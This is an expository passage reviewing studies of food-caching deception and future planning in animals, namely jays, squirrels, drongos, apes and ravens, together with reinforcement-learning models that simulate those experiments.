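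Small samples also limit what we can conclude from the failures. Suppose each jay has a real tendency to behave as predicted in 80 per cent of experiments. If we count only the direction of each bird's response, a significant result requires all seven birds to respond as predicted, because six out of seven happens by chance too often. The probability that all seven do so is 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent. An experiment would miss the tendency about four times in five, and five independent experiments would all miss it about 31 per cent of the time. Amodio and colleagues used somewhat more sensitive tests, but they also reused the same birds, so their experiments were not fully independent. Their results make a very large effect unlikely but do not rule out a modest one. If small studies are more likely to be published when they succeed, the published effects will also tend to be too large.

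The jays may have changed as well. Many of them came from the colonies in the original studies and were about five years older. In this laboratory onlookers could not reach the caches, and the owners later found their food intact, so they could have learned that precautions gained them nothing. This would be a fairly simple form of learning from reward. It has some support from scrub jays, which learned to stop caching where their food kept disappearing if they could soon use a safer place. Zeiträg and Jacobs (2021), in *The elusive perspective of a food thief*, add that some jays kept food to cache later in their home aviaries, which may have made them less keen to cache in a risky place.

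That explanation is speculative and would be hard to test. Amodio and colleagues knew of no other laboratory with Eurasian jays in 2021, and birds that have stopped protecting their food behave just like birds that never could. For now, the evidence that Eurasian jays use an onlooker's view or desire when they cache is too weak to rely on. The failures do not directly contradict the findings on scrub jays' re-caching or the raven experiment, which involved other species and behaviour. But they reduce confidence in results based on six to nine birds, especially results that nobody has repeated independently.

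### Squirrels and drongos

The benefit of misleading thieves is easier to see in two cases from outside the laboratory. According to the National Wildlife Federation, a red squirrel keeps its food in one central area and defends it aggressively. A grey squirrel scatters its nuts over too many places to guard, so it has more to gain from misleading thieves. Michael Steele and colleagues reported in 2008 that wild grey squirrels covered empty holes more often when other squirrels were around. The squirrels also did this more often after people dug up nuts the squirrels had just buried.

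These results do not establish that the squirrels mislead onlookers deliberately, although Northern Woodlands' *Sneaky Squirrels* describes them as doing so. They do make it less likely that the squirrels were only rejecting poor sites, since the presence of other squirrels does not make the soil worse. The empty holes are probably functional deception, although it is not certain that they save nuts. As further precautions, grey squirrels space their caches farther apart and turn their backs when other squirrels are present, but not when the onlookers are birds of the crow family.

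The response to theft suggests that experience matters. A squirrel that sees its nut stolen gets immediate feedback, whereas one that finds a cache empty weeks later can't easily tell which of its actions was at fault. But the theft could also trigger an inherited response, as stress does in the simulated jays. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could raise squirrels without letting them lose a nut, then see whether they cover empty holes the first time another squirrel watches them.

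The fork-tailed drongo gets its reward much faster. This African bird follows other animals, such as meerkats and birds called pied babblers, and gives alarm calls when it sees a predator. It also gives false alarms when one of them has found food, and takes the food if the victim runs for cover. Victims respond less if they hear the same false alarm repeatedly. In 2014 Tom Flower and colleagues reported that drongos, which can mimic the alarm calls of many other species, often changed their call when they tried the same victim again, and were more likely to do so if the previous call had failed. When the researchers played recordings to babblers, the birds kept responding if the call changed.

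The drongo's false alarm calls are clearly functional deception, because the victim leaves its food and the drongo eats it. They are also a good candidate for trial-and-error learning, since a call succeeds or fails within seconds, much as a bluff does for an agent trained to play a game. A model-free learner could lower the value of a call that had just failed and try another, without representing what a babbler believes. But the drongo would not learn from reward how another species' alarm call sounds. It presumably learns that by listening, using an inherited ability to mimic.

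Drongos could be following an inherited rule when they switch calls after a failure. An experimenter could test this by providing food only when a drongo repeats a call that has just failed. A drongo that had learned to switch because switching brought food should gradually stop, while one following a fixed rule would keep switching.

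## Planning for a future need, 2006 to 2021

Planning here means acting now for a later need. Animals that store food seem obvious candidates because the benefit comes late. A squirrel may not eat a buried nut until January, whereas a drongo learns within seconds whether a false alarm has worked. Psychologists do not count storing by itself as planning, and since 2006 several groups have tried to design experiments in which neither past reward nor an inherited routine would lead an animal to the right choice.

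### The strict test

The strict test of planning requires an animal to act for a need it does not currently have, and in a way that has not brought it reward before. Science News' *Bird Plans* illustrates the first requirement with a cat lurking by a mouse hole, which fails because it is already hunting rather than planning a later hunt. The second requirement excludes behaviour that an animal repeats because food has usually followed it.

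The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed a version called the spoon test, named after an Estonian children's story (retold in Scarf, Smith and Stuart, 2014, *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down*). A girl dreams of a party where the guests eat chocolate pudding, but she cannot have any because she did not bring a spoon. The next evening she takes a spoon to bed, although she has no use for it there and doing so has never got her any pudding.

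Storing food for the winter comes close to passing the test. Jacobs and Liman's squirrels cached only once they had eaten well, and Eibl-Eibesfeldt's isolated squirrels buried their first nut although burying had never fed them. Taken literally, these results satisfy both parts of the test. But the isolated squirrels had never experienced a shortage, so they could not have learned to expect one. Natural selection presumably fitted their burying to the winter, and they would have buried the nut regardless of their own future needs. Scrub jays show a similar compulsion. Clayton and Dickinson reported in 1999 that the birds store stones when they have no suitable food. To exclude such routines, an experimenter also has to show that the animal's choice depends on what it has learned about its own future.

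### Apes that saved tools

In the 1920s the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler suggested testing foresight with two rooms that an animal could enter only at different times, one holding a reward and the other the means of getting it. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call used a variant of this design for *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). According to Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead*, they first trained five bonobos and five orangutans to get grapes out of a container by pushing a tube into it, which took at least 11 trials.

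In the first test, an ape could see the container behind a transparent panel but could not reach it. The ape had five minutes to choose from two suitable tools and six useless objects. The experimenters then sent it to a waiting room, cleared away anything it had left, and let it back in an hour later with the panel removed. The ape succeeded if it had taken a suitable tool out, kept it and brought it back. Scarf and colleagues report the result of every trial for the six apes in this test.

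| Ape | Successes in trials 1–8 | Successes in trials 9–16 | Total out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dokana (orangutan) | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Toba (orangutan) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Walter (orangutan) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Kuno (bonobo) | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Limbuko (bonobo) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Joey (bonobo) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Scarf and colleagues put the chance of succeeding by luck at about 13 per cent. They assumed a one in four chance of picking a suitable tool and an even chance of carrying it both ways, though the second figure is a guess. By this standard, Dokana, Toba and Kuno did better than chance after a correction for the number of animals compared. Mulcahy and Call also tested Dokana and Kuno with a 14-hour wait. Kuno brought the right tool back 8 times out of 12 and Dokana 7 times out of 11, according to Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead*.

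An ape that returns the next morning with the right tool appears to have planned ahead. The main objection, which Thomas Suddendorf and others raised, is that training had already made the tool valuable. By conditioned reinforcement, an ape could come to want the tube itself, and every successful trial rewarded it again for taking the tube. *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use* adds that the apes in such experiments often lost their tools and did nothing to secure them against loss or hide them from competitors.

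Suddendorf and his colleagues argue that an ape could learn the answer over repeated trials. Mathias Osvath, a cognitive zoologist at Lund University, replies that associative learning would make the apes do worse over time, because taking the tool no longer led to food straight away. But the six apes together succeeded 19 times in the first half of the trials and 23 times in the second, which is too small a change to support either argument. Three of the six succeeded on their first trial, before they could have learned anything from the test, though they had already learned from the training.

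Mulcahy and Call ran a control to test whether a learned link between tool and food could explain the apes' success. New apes were rewarded if they came back with a hook, but they had nothing to use it on. If the learned link were enough, they should have carried the hook back as readily as the earlier apes had. They did so only 2 times in 16, and Mulcahy and Call concluded that the earlier apes had been planning. Lind points out that the control also removed the act of using the hook, which training had rewarded, and left a longer gap between picking up the hook and getting the food, so the connection would have been harder to learn by association. Two of the four apes also never attempted the task, so the control is weak evidence.

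Later experiments with apes gave mixed results. In 2008 Mathias and Helena Osvath tested two chimpanzees and an orangutan with a hose for sucking up fruit soup. The apes chose the hose in a room where they could not see the soup, and succeeded in 11 or 12 of 14 trials. They did about as well when the objects included a grape and they could take only one object. The same year Valérie Dufour and Elisabeth Sterck reported that seven of ten chimpanzees never succeeded in 17 trials with a hook. Six long-tailed macaques in a 2012 study also failed every trial. Scarf and colleagues argue that macaques are good at learning associations and should have passed if association were sufficient. However, the macaques might have learned the tool's value and still had no inclination to carry it.

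Dufour and Sterck's chimpanzees failed to save a token that they had often exchanged with a person for food. Osvath and Persson (2013), in *Great apes can defer exchange*, take this as evidence that apes do not blindly collect whichever object has earned them the most. But their own two chimpanzees and two orangutans managed the delayed exchange after an average of only 8.5 training trials. This weakens the argument, because the earlier failure may have been specific to those chimpanzees or their test.

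### Breakfast for jays

*Planning for the future by western scrub-jays* (Raby, Alexis, Dickinson and Clayton, 2007) reported an experiment with eight jays. The birds spent alternate mornings in two compartments, one that always had breakfast and one that never did. After two hours they could eat freely for the rest of the day. On the sixth evening they could enter both compartments and, for the first time, had food they could store. They stored more of it in the compartment without breakfast, although nobody had trained them to do so.

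A jay might store more food in a room where it has often been hungry because the room itself makes it feel hungry. The second experiment addressed this possibility by serving breakfast in both rooms, peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. On the test evening, the jays preferred to store peanuts in the kibble room and kibble in the peanut room. Bownds (2007), in *Planning for the future is not uniquely human, Scrub Jays do it!*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that the birds "spontaneously plan for tomorrow without reference to their current motivational state".

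The jays in these experiments stored food only once and had never recovered any from either compartment, so reward could not have taught them where to put it. A simple reward account seems to predict the opposite result in the first experiment, because the room with breakfast was the one the jays had reason to value.

Sohn's *A meal plan for birds* reports that the psychologist Sara Shettleworth thought the results met the definition of planning. She also suggested the most important alternative explanation, now known as compensatory caching, in which jays tend to store each kind of food away from places where they have already found it. To do this, they need to remember what each place has provided, but they don't need to anticipate the next day. The tendency could well have evolved because a thief looking for one kind of food would then find only part of the supply. Wild American crows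 similarly carry walnuts up to two kilometres from the tree before hiding them.

In *Planning, Memory, and Decision Making*, a chapter by Seed, Clayton, Dickinson and colleagues, the original researchers responded by proposing an experiment to test whether the jays were planning for breakfast or just evening out the foods between places. One compartment would offer kibble at breakfast and peanuts in the afternoon, and the other would do the reverse. Each compartment would therefore provide both foods equally often, leaving no imbalance to correct. If the jays still stored in each compartment the food it would lack at breakfast, they would have to be using the time of day at which each food was offered.

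### Storing food while full of it

The breakfast experiments are strongest on the second part of the strict test. Two other experiments focused on the first part, the absence of a present need. Correia, Dickinson and Clayton tested scrub jays in 2007, and Cheke and Clayton tested Eurasian jays in 2012. Both experiments relied on specific satiety, a jay's loss of interest in a food it has just eaten, as did Ostojić and colleagues' later work with onlookers.

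An experimenter feeds a jay peanuts until it is full, then lets it store peanuts and another food. Before the jay can return to its stores, the experimenter fills it with the other food, so that it now wants peanuts. A jay that followed its appetite when storing would store the other food, which it would not want later. In both studies, the jays came to store the food they would want later, even though they had little desire for it at the time. Correia and colleagues compared separate groups of birds, while Cheke and Clayton compared each bird's behaviour under different conditions.

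However, the jays stored food in several sessions and recovered it in between. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes how this could have taught them what to store. When a jay digs up a peanut that it now wants, it may remember storing it, and the reward may reinforce that action. In the second and third sessions, the jay would then repeat the storing choices that had been rewarded. This explanation, the mnemonic association hypothesis, does not require the jay to think about the future when it stores food.

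This explanation is reasonable, and it shows how an animal might learn from rewards that arrive long after Thorndike's 500 seconds. It requires the bird to remember in some detail what it stored and where, which the waxworm experiments suggest scrub jays can do. If it is right, the satiety experiments fail the second part of the strict test, because similar choices had already been rewarded by the time the jays chose correctly.

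The hypothesis cannot explain the breakfast experiments, because the jays in them had no earlier stores to recover. Compensatory caching can explain those experiments, and Amodio and colleagues observe that the two hypotheses together cover all the published results with jays. Planning would explain the results on its own, which is some advantage but not a decisive one, because an animal could easily have both an inherited tendency to spread its stores and an ability to learn from recovering them.

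### Ravens, stones and bottle caps

Critics of the jay experiments could point out that jays specialise in storing food. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath therefore gave ravens two tasks for which they argued that ravens have no inherited predisposition. In one, a raven put a stone into an apparatus to release food. In the other, it traded a bottle cap to a person for food.

The ravens had at least eight training trials with the stone and 35 with the bottle cap. They also had five minutes to handle the other objects from the tests and learn that these brought no reward. In each test a raven chose one object from a selection, and in all but the last test it had to wait before using the object. Lind gives the following details, listed in the order of the tests.

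| Delay before use | Small food reward among the objects? | Trials with the stone | Trials with the bottle cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 14 | 36 |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 14 | 14 |
| 17 hours | No | 6 | 6 |
| None | Yes | 14 | 14 |

The ravens did much better throughout than random choice, which would have been right 25 per cent of the time, or 20 per cent when the small reward, a piece of dog kibble, was among the objects. They chose correctly less often when the kibble was first included, but almost always did so in the last two tests. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens plan flexibly and do so as well as great apes.

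Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Suddendorf objected that the ravens could have relied on what they had learned in training. The objection is more serious here than for the apes, because the ravens had more practice and had also learned which objects were worthless. On the first trial, a raven could not have known that it would have to wait, or for how long. It had learned in training that the bottle cap led to good food, and it picked the bottle cap. By later trials it could have learned about the delay, but by then its correct choices had also earned it food in the test.

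A bottle cap that has repeatedly led to a large reward can itself be worth more to a raven than a small piece of food, so a raven could refuse the kibble without exercising self-control for the sake of the future. Lind notes that bluegill sunfish, shore crabs, great tits and redshanks all pass over poor prey when they can expect better, which few people would take as evidence that a shore crab plans. His simulated learners, which cannot represent the future, also reproduced the broad pattern of the ape and raven results.

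In their reply, Osvath and Kabadayi (2018) defended the claim and defined flexible planning as making decisions about a future that the animal cannot currently perceive, in areas for which it has no predisposition. The ravens seem to satisfy this definition, but as Lind points out, so does any learner with conditioned reinforcement. The definition leaves out the second part of the strict test, and the dispute is largely about whether that part is necessary. It is clearly necessary for deciding whether reward learning is sufficient.

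A better version of the experiment would train the raven first and then change what it needs, much as devaluation changes the value of a rat's lever press. For example, after the stone and the bottle cap had earned it food equally often, the raven could learn that the apparatus would be present the next day but the person would not. If the raven had never made such a choice before, choosing the stone would then depend on which future it expected.

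### Two failures in 2021

Amodio and colleagues, including Clayton, tested whether planning or compensatory caching better explained where Eurasian jays stored food. Each morning for nine days, a bird entered one of three compartments in a fixed rotation. In the second of two experiments, food was present on alternate days. Because the compartments repeated every three days and the food every two, a compartment that had usually held food could be due to be empty on the bird's next visit. The table shows the schedule for birds that found food on the first day.

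| Compartment | Food on past visits | Next visit | Planning predicts | Compensatory caching predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Day 1 yes, day 4 no, day 7 yes | Day 10, no food | More stored | Less stored |
| Second | Day 2 no, day 5 yes, day 8 no | Day 11, food | Less stored | More stored |
| Third | Day 3 yes, day 6 no, day 9 yes | Day 12, no food | More stored, unless the bird plans only for the next day | Less stored |

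On the afternoon of the ninth day, each bird could store food in all three compartments. The three birds on this schedule spread it almost evenly. One stored 3, 2 and 2 items in the first, second and third compartments, another stored 8, 7 and 7, and the last stored 9, 8 and 8. The other three birds had the opposite schedule. Two of them stored somewhat more where food had been scarcer, as compensatory caching predicts, and the third did so only partly. One of these birds stored only two items in total.

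Amodio and colleagues calculated the probability of each explanation given the data and the set of statistical models they compared. The probability was 0.72 for even spreading, 0.16 for compensatory caching and 0.002 for the best version of planning. The evidence against compensatory caching is weak, since even spreading was only 4.5 times as probable. The evidence against planning is much stronger, at least for planning that would show up clearly in a task like this.

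Their first experiment used two foods, peanuts and macadamia nuts, instead of food and no food. Individual preferences for one of the nuts explained the results far better than either hypothesis, with a probability of 0.997. But one of the six birds stored nothing, and another stored a single item. The little support for planning came from one bird, Lisbon.

These experiments were considerably harder than the breakfast study. Raby's jays only had to learn that one room had breakfast and another did not. Amodio's jays had to keep track of two overlapping cycles after three 15-minute visits to each compartment, and wild jays probably never encounter food that comes and goes this way. Amodio's jays could also see other jays using the same compartments, and each had only one test per experiment. A jay that could plan for a missing breakfast might easily have failed these tests.

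Martin, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *No evidence for future planning in Canada jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*, followed the original study more closely. They gave Canada jays, which also store food, a procedure that had produced evidence of planning in scrub jays, and tested whether the birds would store food where they would predictably lack it. The Canada jays instead stored food where it had usually been available. Martin and colleagues suggest reconsidering whether complex cognition explains how jays store food.

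This result is as hard to explain by compensatory caching as by planning, at least if the tendency is supposed to be general among jays. It fits the simple reward account, in which a place that has provided food becomes attractive. Canada jays may differ from scrub jays, so the result cannot show that the scrub jay finding was wrong. But in early 2021 Amodio and colleagues were still calling for the breakfast experiments to be repeated with scrub jays, so the best evidence for planning in birds came from one small study.

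### Where past reward is not enough

If the breakfast results are sound, they are the clearest case of an animal doing something that past reward for the same action cannot explain. The experiments do not show whether the animal acted on an expectation about the next morning or on an inherited tendency to even out supplies. Explaining the satiety results also requires something beyond reward, but only a memory that connects a recovered peanut with the act of storing it. The trained value of the tools and tokens is enough to explain most of the apes' and ravens' successes, although Dokana could also have had some idea of where she would be in the morning.

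Seed and colleagues proposed another experiment, whose results would be harder to explain away. Jays would first learn that one food rots in storage while another ripens. Separately, using peanuts, which do neither, they would learn that they can return to one tray soon and to a second tray only after a long wait. They would then get the rotting and ripening foods together with the two trays for the first time. A jay that put the rotting food in the early tray and the ripening food in the late one would be combining two things it had learned separately. No earlier reward could have taught it that combination, and a tendency to spread food evenly would not produce it.

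## Simple learning models of the animal experiments, 2016 to 2025

Researchers can test whether an ape or a jay could have learned its behaviour from reward by writing down a learning rule and putting a simulated animal through the same experiment. This gives a firmer answer than intuitions about what such learning can achieve, which disputes often rely on. In *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016) developed the rule that Lind later applied to apes and ravens. They call it chaining because it links single actions into sequences that end in reward.

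### Learning a sequence from its end

Lind's two equations for conditioned reinforcement come from this model. The simulated animal moves between states that it can recognise, such as having a tube in front of it or tasting fruit. After each action, the response value v of that action and the stimulus value w of the state it started from both move part of the way towards the total value of the next state, inborn and learned. The inborn value u is positive for food, negative for injury and slightly negative for states that merely use up time. The animal then chooses between actions according to their response values:

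P(action) = e^(βv) / (sum of e^(βv) over all available actions)

At β = 0 the model chooses at random, and at a high β it almost always takes the action with the highest v. In between, it mostly uses what it has learned but sometimes tries another action.

In this example, an ape takes a tool, comes to an apparatus and uses the tool to get food. Lind set both learning rates at 0.2, the value of the food at 6 and every initial v at 1. The table uses these settings, with w starting at 0, and leaves out the small cost he gave each action.

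| After trial | v of taking the tool | The same v in a learner without w | v of using the tool | w of the apparatus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 2.80 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 0.51 | 3.44 | 2.93 |

On the first trial, taking the tool leads only to an apparatus that has no value yet, so v falls to 1 + 0.2(0 − 1) = 0.80. Using the tool then brings food, and the apparatus gains a value of 0.2 × 6 = 1.20. On the second trial, taking the tool leads to an apparatus worth 1.20, so v rises to 0.80 + 0.2(1.20 − 0.80) = 0.88. In a learner without w, the apparatus never gains value, and v shrinks by a fifth on each trial. That learner would learn to use the tool at the apparatus but would lose interest in picking it up.

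The rule also has a mathematical justification. Let w*(S) be the total reward that an animal can expect after state S if it goes on behaving as it does now. Then

w*(S) = Σ P(S') [u(S') + w*(S')]

The sum covers every state S' that might come next, and P(S') is its probability. The reward to come therefore equals the reward expected at the next step plus all the reward expected after that. Biologists use such equations, called Bellman equations, to calculate optimal behaviour, but this requires complete knowledge of the environment. Enquist and colleagues show that the w update uses only what the animal has just experienced, yet moves, on average, towards a solution of the same equation. Chaining is thus an explicit version of the learning claim. An animal that follows it will come close to maximising total reward within its lifetime if it can tell the states apart, learns in small steps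 and keeps exploring.

### How long the learning takes

A learning rule that eventually finds the best behaviour may still be too slow for a real animal, because the first reward has to come by chance. Suppose a task takes l correct actions in a row, the animal has m actions to choose from at each step, and every mistake sends it back to the start. The animal will need at least about m^l attempts. With ten possible actions, a sequence of four steps takes about 10,000 attempts.

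The number falls sharply if the animal sometimes starts the task near its end. For example, Enquist and colleagues suggest that a squirrel may find a hazelnut with a weakened shell and learn to pry it open before it has mastered biting and cracking. Inherited tendencies also help by narrowing the range of actions the animal tries. Halving that range leaves about 6 per cent of the possible four-step sequences.

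Enquist and colleagues tested the rule on one of the hardest cases in nature, the chimpanzees of Bossou in Guinea, which crack nuts with stones. The full sequence has five actions, and young chimpanzees do about 40 different things with nuts and stones, which allows roughly 100 million sequences. A simulated chimpanzee became proficient after about 1,500 attempts. Three out of four mistakes did not send it back to the start, and once in every hundred attempts it got a nut that was already open, as young chimpanzees do when they steal from their mothers. Real chimpanzees don't master the skill until they are three and a half to five years old, so 1,500 attempts is realistic. But that figure depends on probabilities the researchers chose, so the simulation shows only that reward learning could be fast enough.

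The model can also reproduce some failures. Enquist and colleagues gave a simulated raccoon a higher β for keeping a token than for its other actions. Like the Brelands' raccoon, it first learned to deposit the token for food and later held on to it. The bias had no effect until the token had gained value by preceding food, which would explain why this failure appeared only with training. Natural selection could set such biases and the learning rates, as well as the inborn values.

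### The ape and raven experiments in simulation

Lind put 500 simulated subjects through the training and tests of each study, in the original order and with the same learning settings throughout. Useful and useless objects began with equal values. The simulated ravens had five unrewarded experiences with the useless objects, to represent the time the real ravens had spent handling them.

Like the real animals, the simulated ones chose the useful objects much more often than they would have by chance. The apes' scores rose while they worked with the tube and fell when the tests switched to the hook. The ravens did better than the apes from the start, which Lind attributes to their longer training and their experience with the useless objects. The ravens' score also dropped when the delayed test first included kibble and became almost perfect when the experimenters removed the delay. In the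 delayed tests, only every other choice of the right object led to food, but every such choice could when there was no delay.

The ravens' preference for the cap over the kibble follows from the same arithmetic as the table. After 35 rewarded trials, the value of taking the bottle cap is about 5.98. Lind set the value of the kibble at 2, and five unrewarded tries reduce the value of a useless object to 0.8⁵, or 0.33. With β at 1, a raven facing the cap, the kibble and three useless objects would choose the cap about 97 per cent of the time. Simulated ravens without w instead took the kibble more and more often, because the cap never became valuable. So the simplest kind of associative learning fails these tests, but an experiment that rules out only that kind leaves conditioned reinforcement as a possible explanation.

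The simulation also differed from the real animals' behaviour in several places. Real ravens did better with the stone than simulated ones, perhaps because they had grown up handling objects and working with people. When kibble was first available, the real ravens' choice of the bottle cap fell further than the model predicted. The largest mismatch was in the control with the unused hook, where the simulated apes succeeded more often than the real ones. Lind points out that a larger penalty for unrewarded actions would reduce the gap. Mulcahy and Call designed this control to separate planning from association, so the mismatch is a problem for the model, even if the control is weak.

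A more general limitation is that Lind assumed the animals already knew how to hold objects and move between rooms. His model therefore explains an ape's choice of the tube better than it explains why the ape would keep the tube for an hour and bring it back. It also treats the delay as a series of uneventful minutes in which the stored values do not fade, so waiting 17 hours is hardly more difficult than waiting 15 minutes. That is reasonable for a well-trained habit. Lind seems right to conclude that these experiments cannot rule out associative learning, but his simulation doesn't rule out planning either. He left out the experiments on jays because his model does not include hunger that varies by food.

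### A simulated jay

Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023) modelled the jay experiments in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*. Johanni Brea and Wulfram Gerstner are computational neuroscientists in Lausanne, and Clayton had run many of the original experiments. Their main model, the Plastic Caching Model, has three parts that they can remove separately.

The first part controls hunger. The simulated bird has a separate hunger level for each food, which falls while that food is in its stomach and rises again when the stomach is empty. A bird full of peanuts can therefore still want worms. Hunger affects how likely the bird is to eat a food, cache it or search for it.

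The associative memory records each caching event. When the bird hides a worm in a tray, the model strengthens a connection from the tray's appearance and position to "worm". It then moves this connection through seven layers as time passes. The first four layers each cover one day, and the last holds everything older than 15 days. When the bird sees the tray again, "worm" becomes active in the layer that matches the age of the cache, so the bird can recover what it stored, where, and how long ago.

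The model also learns a weight for each combination of food and layer, representing how fresh that food is likely to be at that age. One rotten cricket lowers the weight for all crickets of the same age, including those in trays the bird hasn't reopened. This lets the model reproduce the cricket experiment, in which jays that learned food had spoiled in one store applied that information to another.

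The third part is a set of caching weights, which determine how readily the bird stores a particular food in a particular tray. They lie between 0 and 1 and change when the bird tries to recover food. If it finds nothing or spoiled food, the weight loses a fixed fraction of its value. If it finds fresh food, the weight moves part of the way towards 1, and further if the bird currently wants to eat that food.

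In 2007 Selvino de Kort and colleagues reported an experiment that shows the effect of the caching weights. Jays could cache worms in tray A but not in tray B, which had a transparent cover. The experimenters then secretly moved the worms from A to B for four of the jays and left them in place for four others. A day after the birds cached, the experimenters uncovered B and let them search both trays. After two rounds, the birds could cache in either tray. Those that had lost their worms from A now preferred B, while the others still preferred A.

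In the model, a bird that looks at tray A remembers the worm it hid there. If it searches and finds nothing, the weight for caching worms in A falls. The next table uses invented values. The starting weight is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.2 and the bird is eager for worms.

| Searches of tray A | Weight for worms in A if the worms are gone | Weight for worms in A if they are still there |
|---|---|---|
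| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The bird in the model changes where it caches without imagining a future theft. The model also solves the problem of the delay between caching and its outcome. *A Memory-Augmented Reinforcement Learning Model of Food Caching Behaviour in Birds* (Brea and Gerstner, 2019), an earlier version of the work, explains that the caching connections don't have to keep a trace of the original decision for days. Remembering the cache reactivates the neurons that were active when the bird stored the food, so the outcome can change the connections between them within seconds. This is a neural version of the mnemonic association hypothesis.

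For the breakfast experiments, which involved no earlier recoveries of cached food, Brea and colleagues added a rule that slowly raises the weight for caching a food wherever the bird has been very hungry for it. A jay that gets only peanuts for breakfast in one room stays hungry for kibble there, and later stores more kibble in that room. As they acknowledge, this behaves like compensatory caching. The rule responds to hunger and doesn't require a reward after caching. Their conclusion that model-free reinforcement learning is sufficient for the planning experiments is therefore somewhat misleading here, because the extra caching comes mostly from an inbuilt response.

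### How well the simulated jays match the real ones

Brea and colleagues translated 28 published experiments into a common programming language and extracted 1,568 data points to compare with their simulations. They identified one to three key statistical tests in each experiment, and counted a simulated run as a reproduction only if every test matched the original in being significant or non-significant. On average, 48 to 55 per cent of runs reproduced the original results when the simulations used the original numbers of birds (4 to 24), and 85 to 90 per cent did when they used ten times as many.

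The first figure looks poor largely because the experiments were small. Even if the model were exactly right, repeating a typical jay experiment with the same number of birds would give the same pattern of significant results only about half the time. Brea and colleagues suggest that a small sample of six birds may also explain the failure to find planning in Canada jays. That could explain a missing effect, but the Canada jays showed the opposite effect, which a small sample explains less convincingly.

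Brea and colleagues compared the Plastic Caching Model with a planner that differs only in how it decides where to cache. The planner keeps a record of the trays it has seen, how hungry it was and what it found. Before caching, it looks for past occasions that resemble the last few events, replays up to six of the events that followed and adds up the outcomes, giving less weight to later ones. This is a simple form of what psychologists call mental time travel. In the experiment with trays A and B, the planner avoids A because the replay includes an empty tray. The planner fitted the 28 experiments no better than the Plastic Caching Model. Brea and colleagues accept that other planners might do better, but a planner is evidently not needed to explain the existing experiments.

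A good fit was also fairly easy to achieve, because Brea and colleagues adjusted the model separately for nearly every experiment. Their models had up to 45 parameters, and for each one they fitted two numbers to describe how it varied between birds. The effective number is smaller, because many parameters concern foods that are absent from a given experiment, but one of the breakfast experiments supplied only five data points. When they tried to fit all the experiments with a single set of values, the model did not capture how much results varied between experiments. They suggest that the season or other unrecorded conditions might be responsible. So far they have shown that a mechanism of this kind can be adjusted to match each experiment, which is a weaker result than matching all of them with one set of values.

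### The memory was there from the start

To find out what each part contributed, Brea and colleagues removed them one after another and fitted each reduced model again.

| Model | 5 experiments on satiety | 11 on memory | 11 on planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Good | Good | Good |
| No changes in caching weights | Good | Good | Worse |
| No associative memory either | Good | Worse | Worse |
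| No hunger either | Worse | Worse | Worse |

The remaining experiment was a control without the associative memory, and no adjustment of the other parts could reproduce the results on memory. The simulated birds learned from reward which memories to act on, such as those of fresh worms, but their ability to store a memory after one event and track its age was built in. The signal that fixes a memory indicates that the bird has cached something, and it comes before the bird recovers any food from the cache.

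Brea and Gerstner say that the memory is specialised for caching. They expect that an agent with a more flexible memory could also learn from reward to cache and recover food, but that it might need many more attempts to become efficient. Young birds have little time to practise, since some begin caching at six weeks of age, so Brea and Gerstner think evolution may well have provided the specialised memory. The simulated jay recalls the food in a tray when it sees the tray, but wanting a food does not make it recall which trays contain it. If it had caches all over a wood and was hungry, it would remember its worms only when it happened to see one of the sites. Nobody has yet tested whether real jays have this limitation.

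Enquist and colleagues also allow for specialised memory. They note that a Clark's nutcracker can remember its caches for months, but the colour of a light for not much more than a minute. Any learner that remembers longer sequences of events has more sequences to learn about. An animal that can distinguish n stimuli would have to learn about each of n² pairs or n³ sequences of three, and would experience each one less often. They suggest that selection has therefore favoured special-purpose memories over a better general one.

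Lind and Vinken, in *Can associative learning be the general process for intelligent behavior*, contrast the hypothesis that associative learning underlies all learning in non-human animals with the hypothesis that intelligent behaviour requires additional, separately evolved learning processes. The simulated jay is hard to assign to either side of this long-running debate because it combines a general rule for learning from outcomes with a memory that probably only a food-storing animal would need.

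### From a sufficient model to a simple animal

In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for it. This rule, known as Morgan's canon, seems to favour the simulated ravens and jays over planners, although Morgan later added that it does not exclude a higher process when there is independent evidence that the animal has it. In rats, for example, the devaluation experiments provide such evidence for some model-based learning.

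It is also unclear which model of the jays is lower or simpler. The planner and the Plastic Caching Model represent hunger and memory in the same way, and differ only in whether the bird replays past events or adjusts its caching weights. Brea and colleagues could connect the weights to known kinds of change in the brain, but found no simple neural mechanism for the whole process of replaying and planning. The weights are therefore the safer hypothesis for now, though partly because neuroscientists know so little about planning.

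When two models fit the data equally well, any preference between them has to come from other evidence. Enquist and colleagues reasonably argue that animal trainers have used conditioned reinforcement with well over 100 species, and that chaining could evolve from simpler associative learning by adding only conditioned reinforcement. A raven therefore almost certainly has the learning mechanisms that Lind's model requires, though it may have others too. Enquist and colleagues go too far when they suggest that chaining and inherited tendencies may suffice to explain how most, if not all, other animals come to behave optimally, because their own evidence shows only that the model can produce such behaviour in a few examples.

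The philosopher Marta Halina objects to using associative learning as a null hypothesis, the explanation that stands until an experiment rejects it. She argues that a sufficiently powerful form of associative learning can explain success in the standard tests of causal reasoning. She therefore thinks researchers should compare a wider range of hypotheses and study animals' errors, biases and limits as well as their successes, rather than devise more tests to reject associative learning. Experiments with six or eight birds strengthen her point, because they will often fail to reject the null hypothesis even when it is false.

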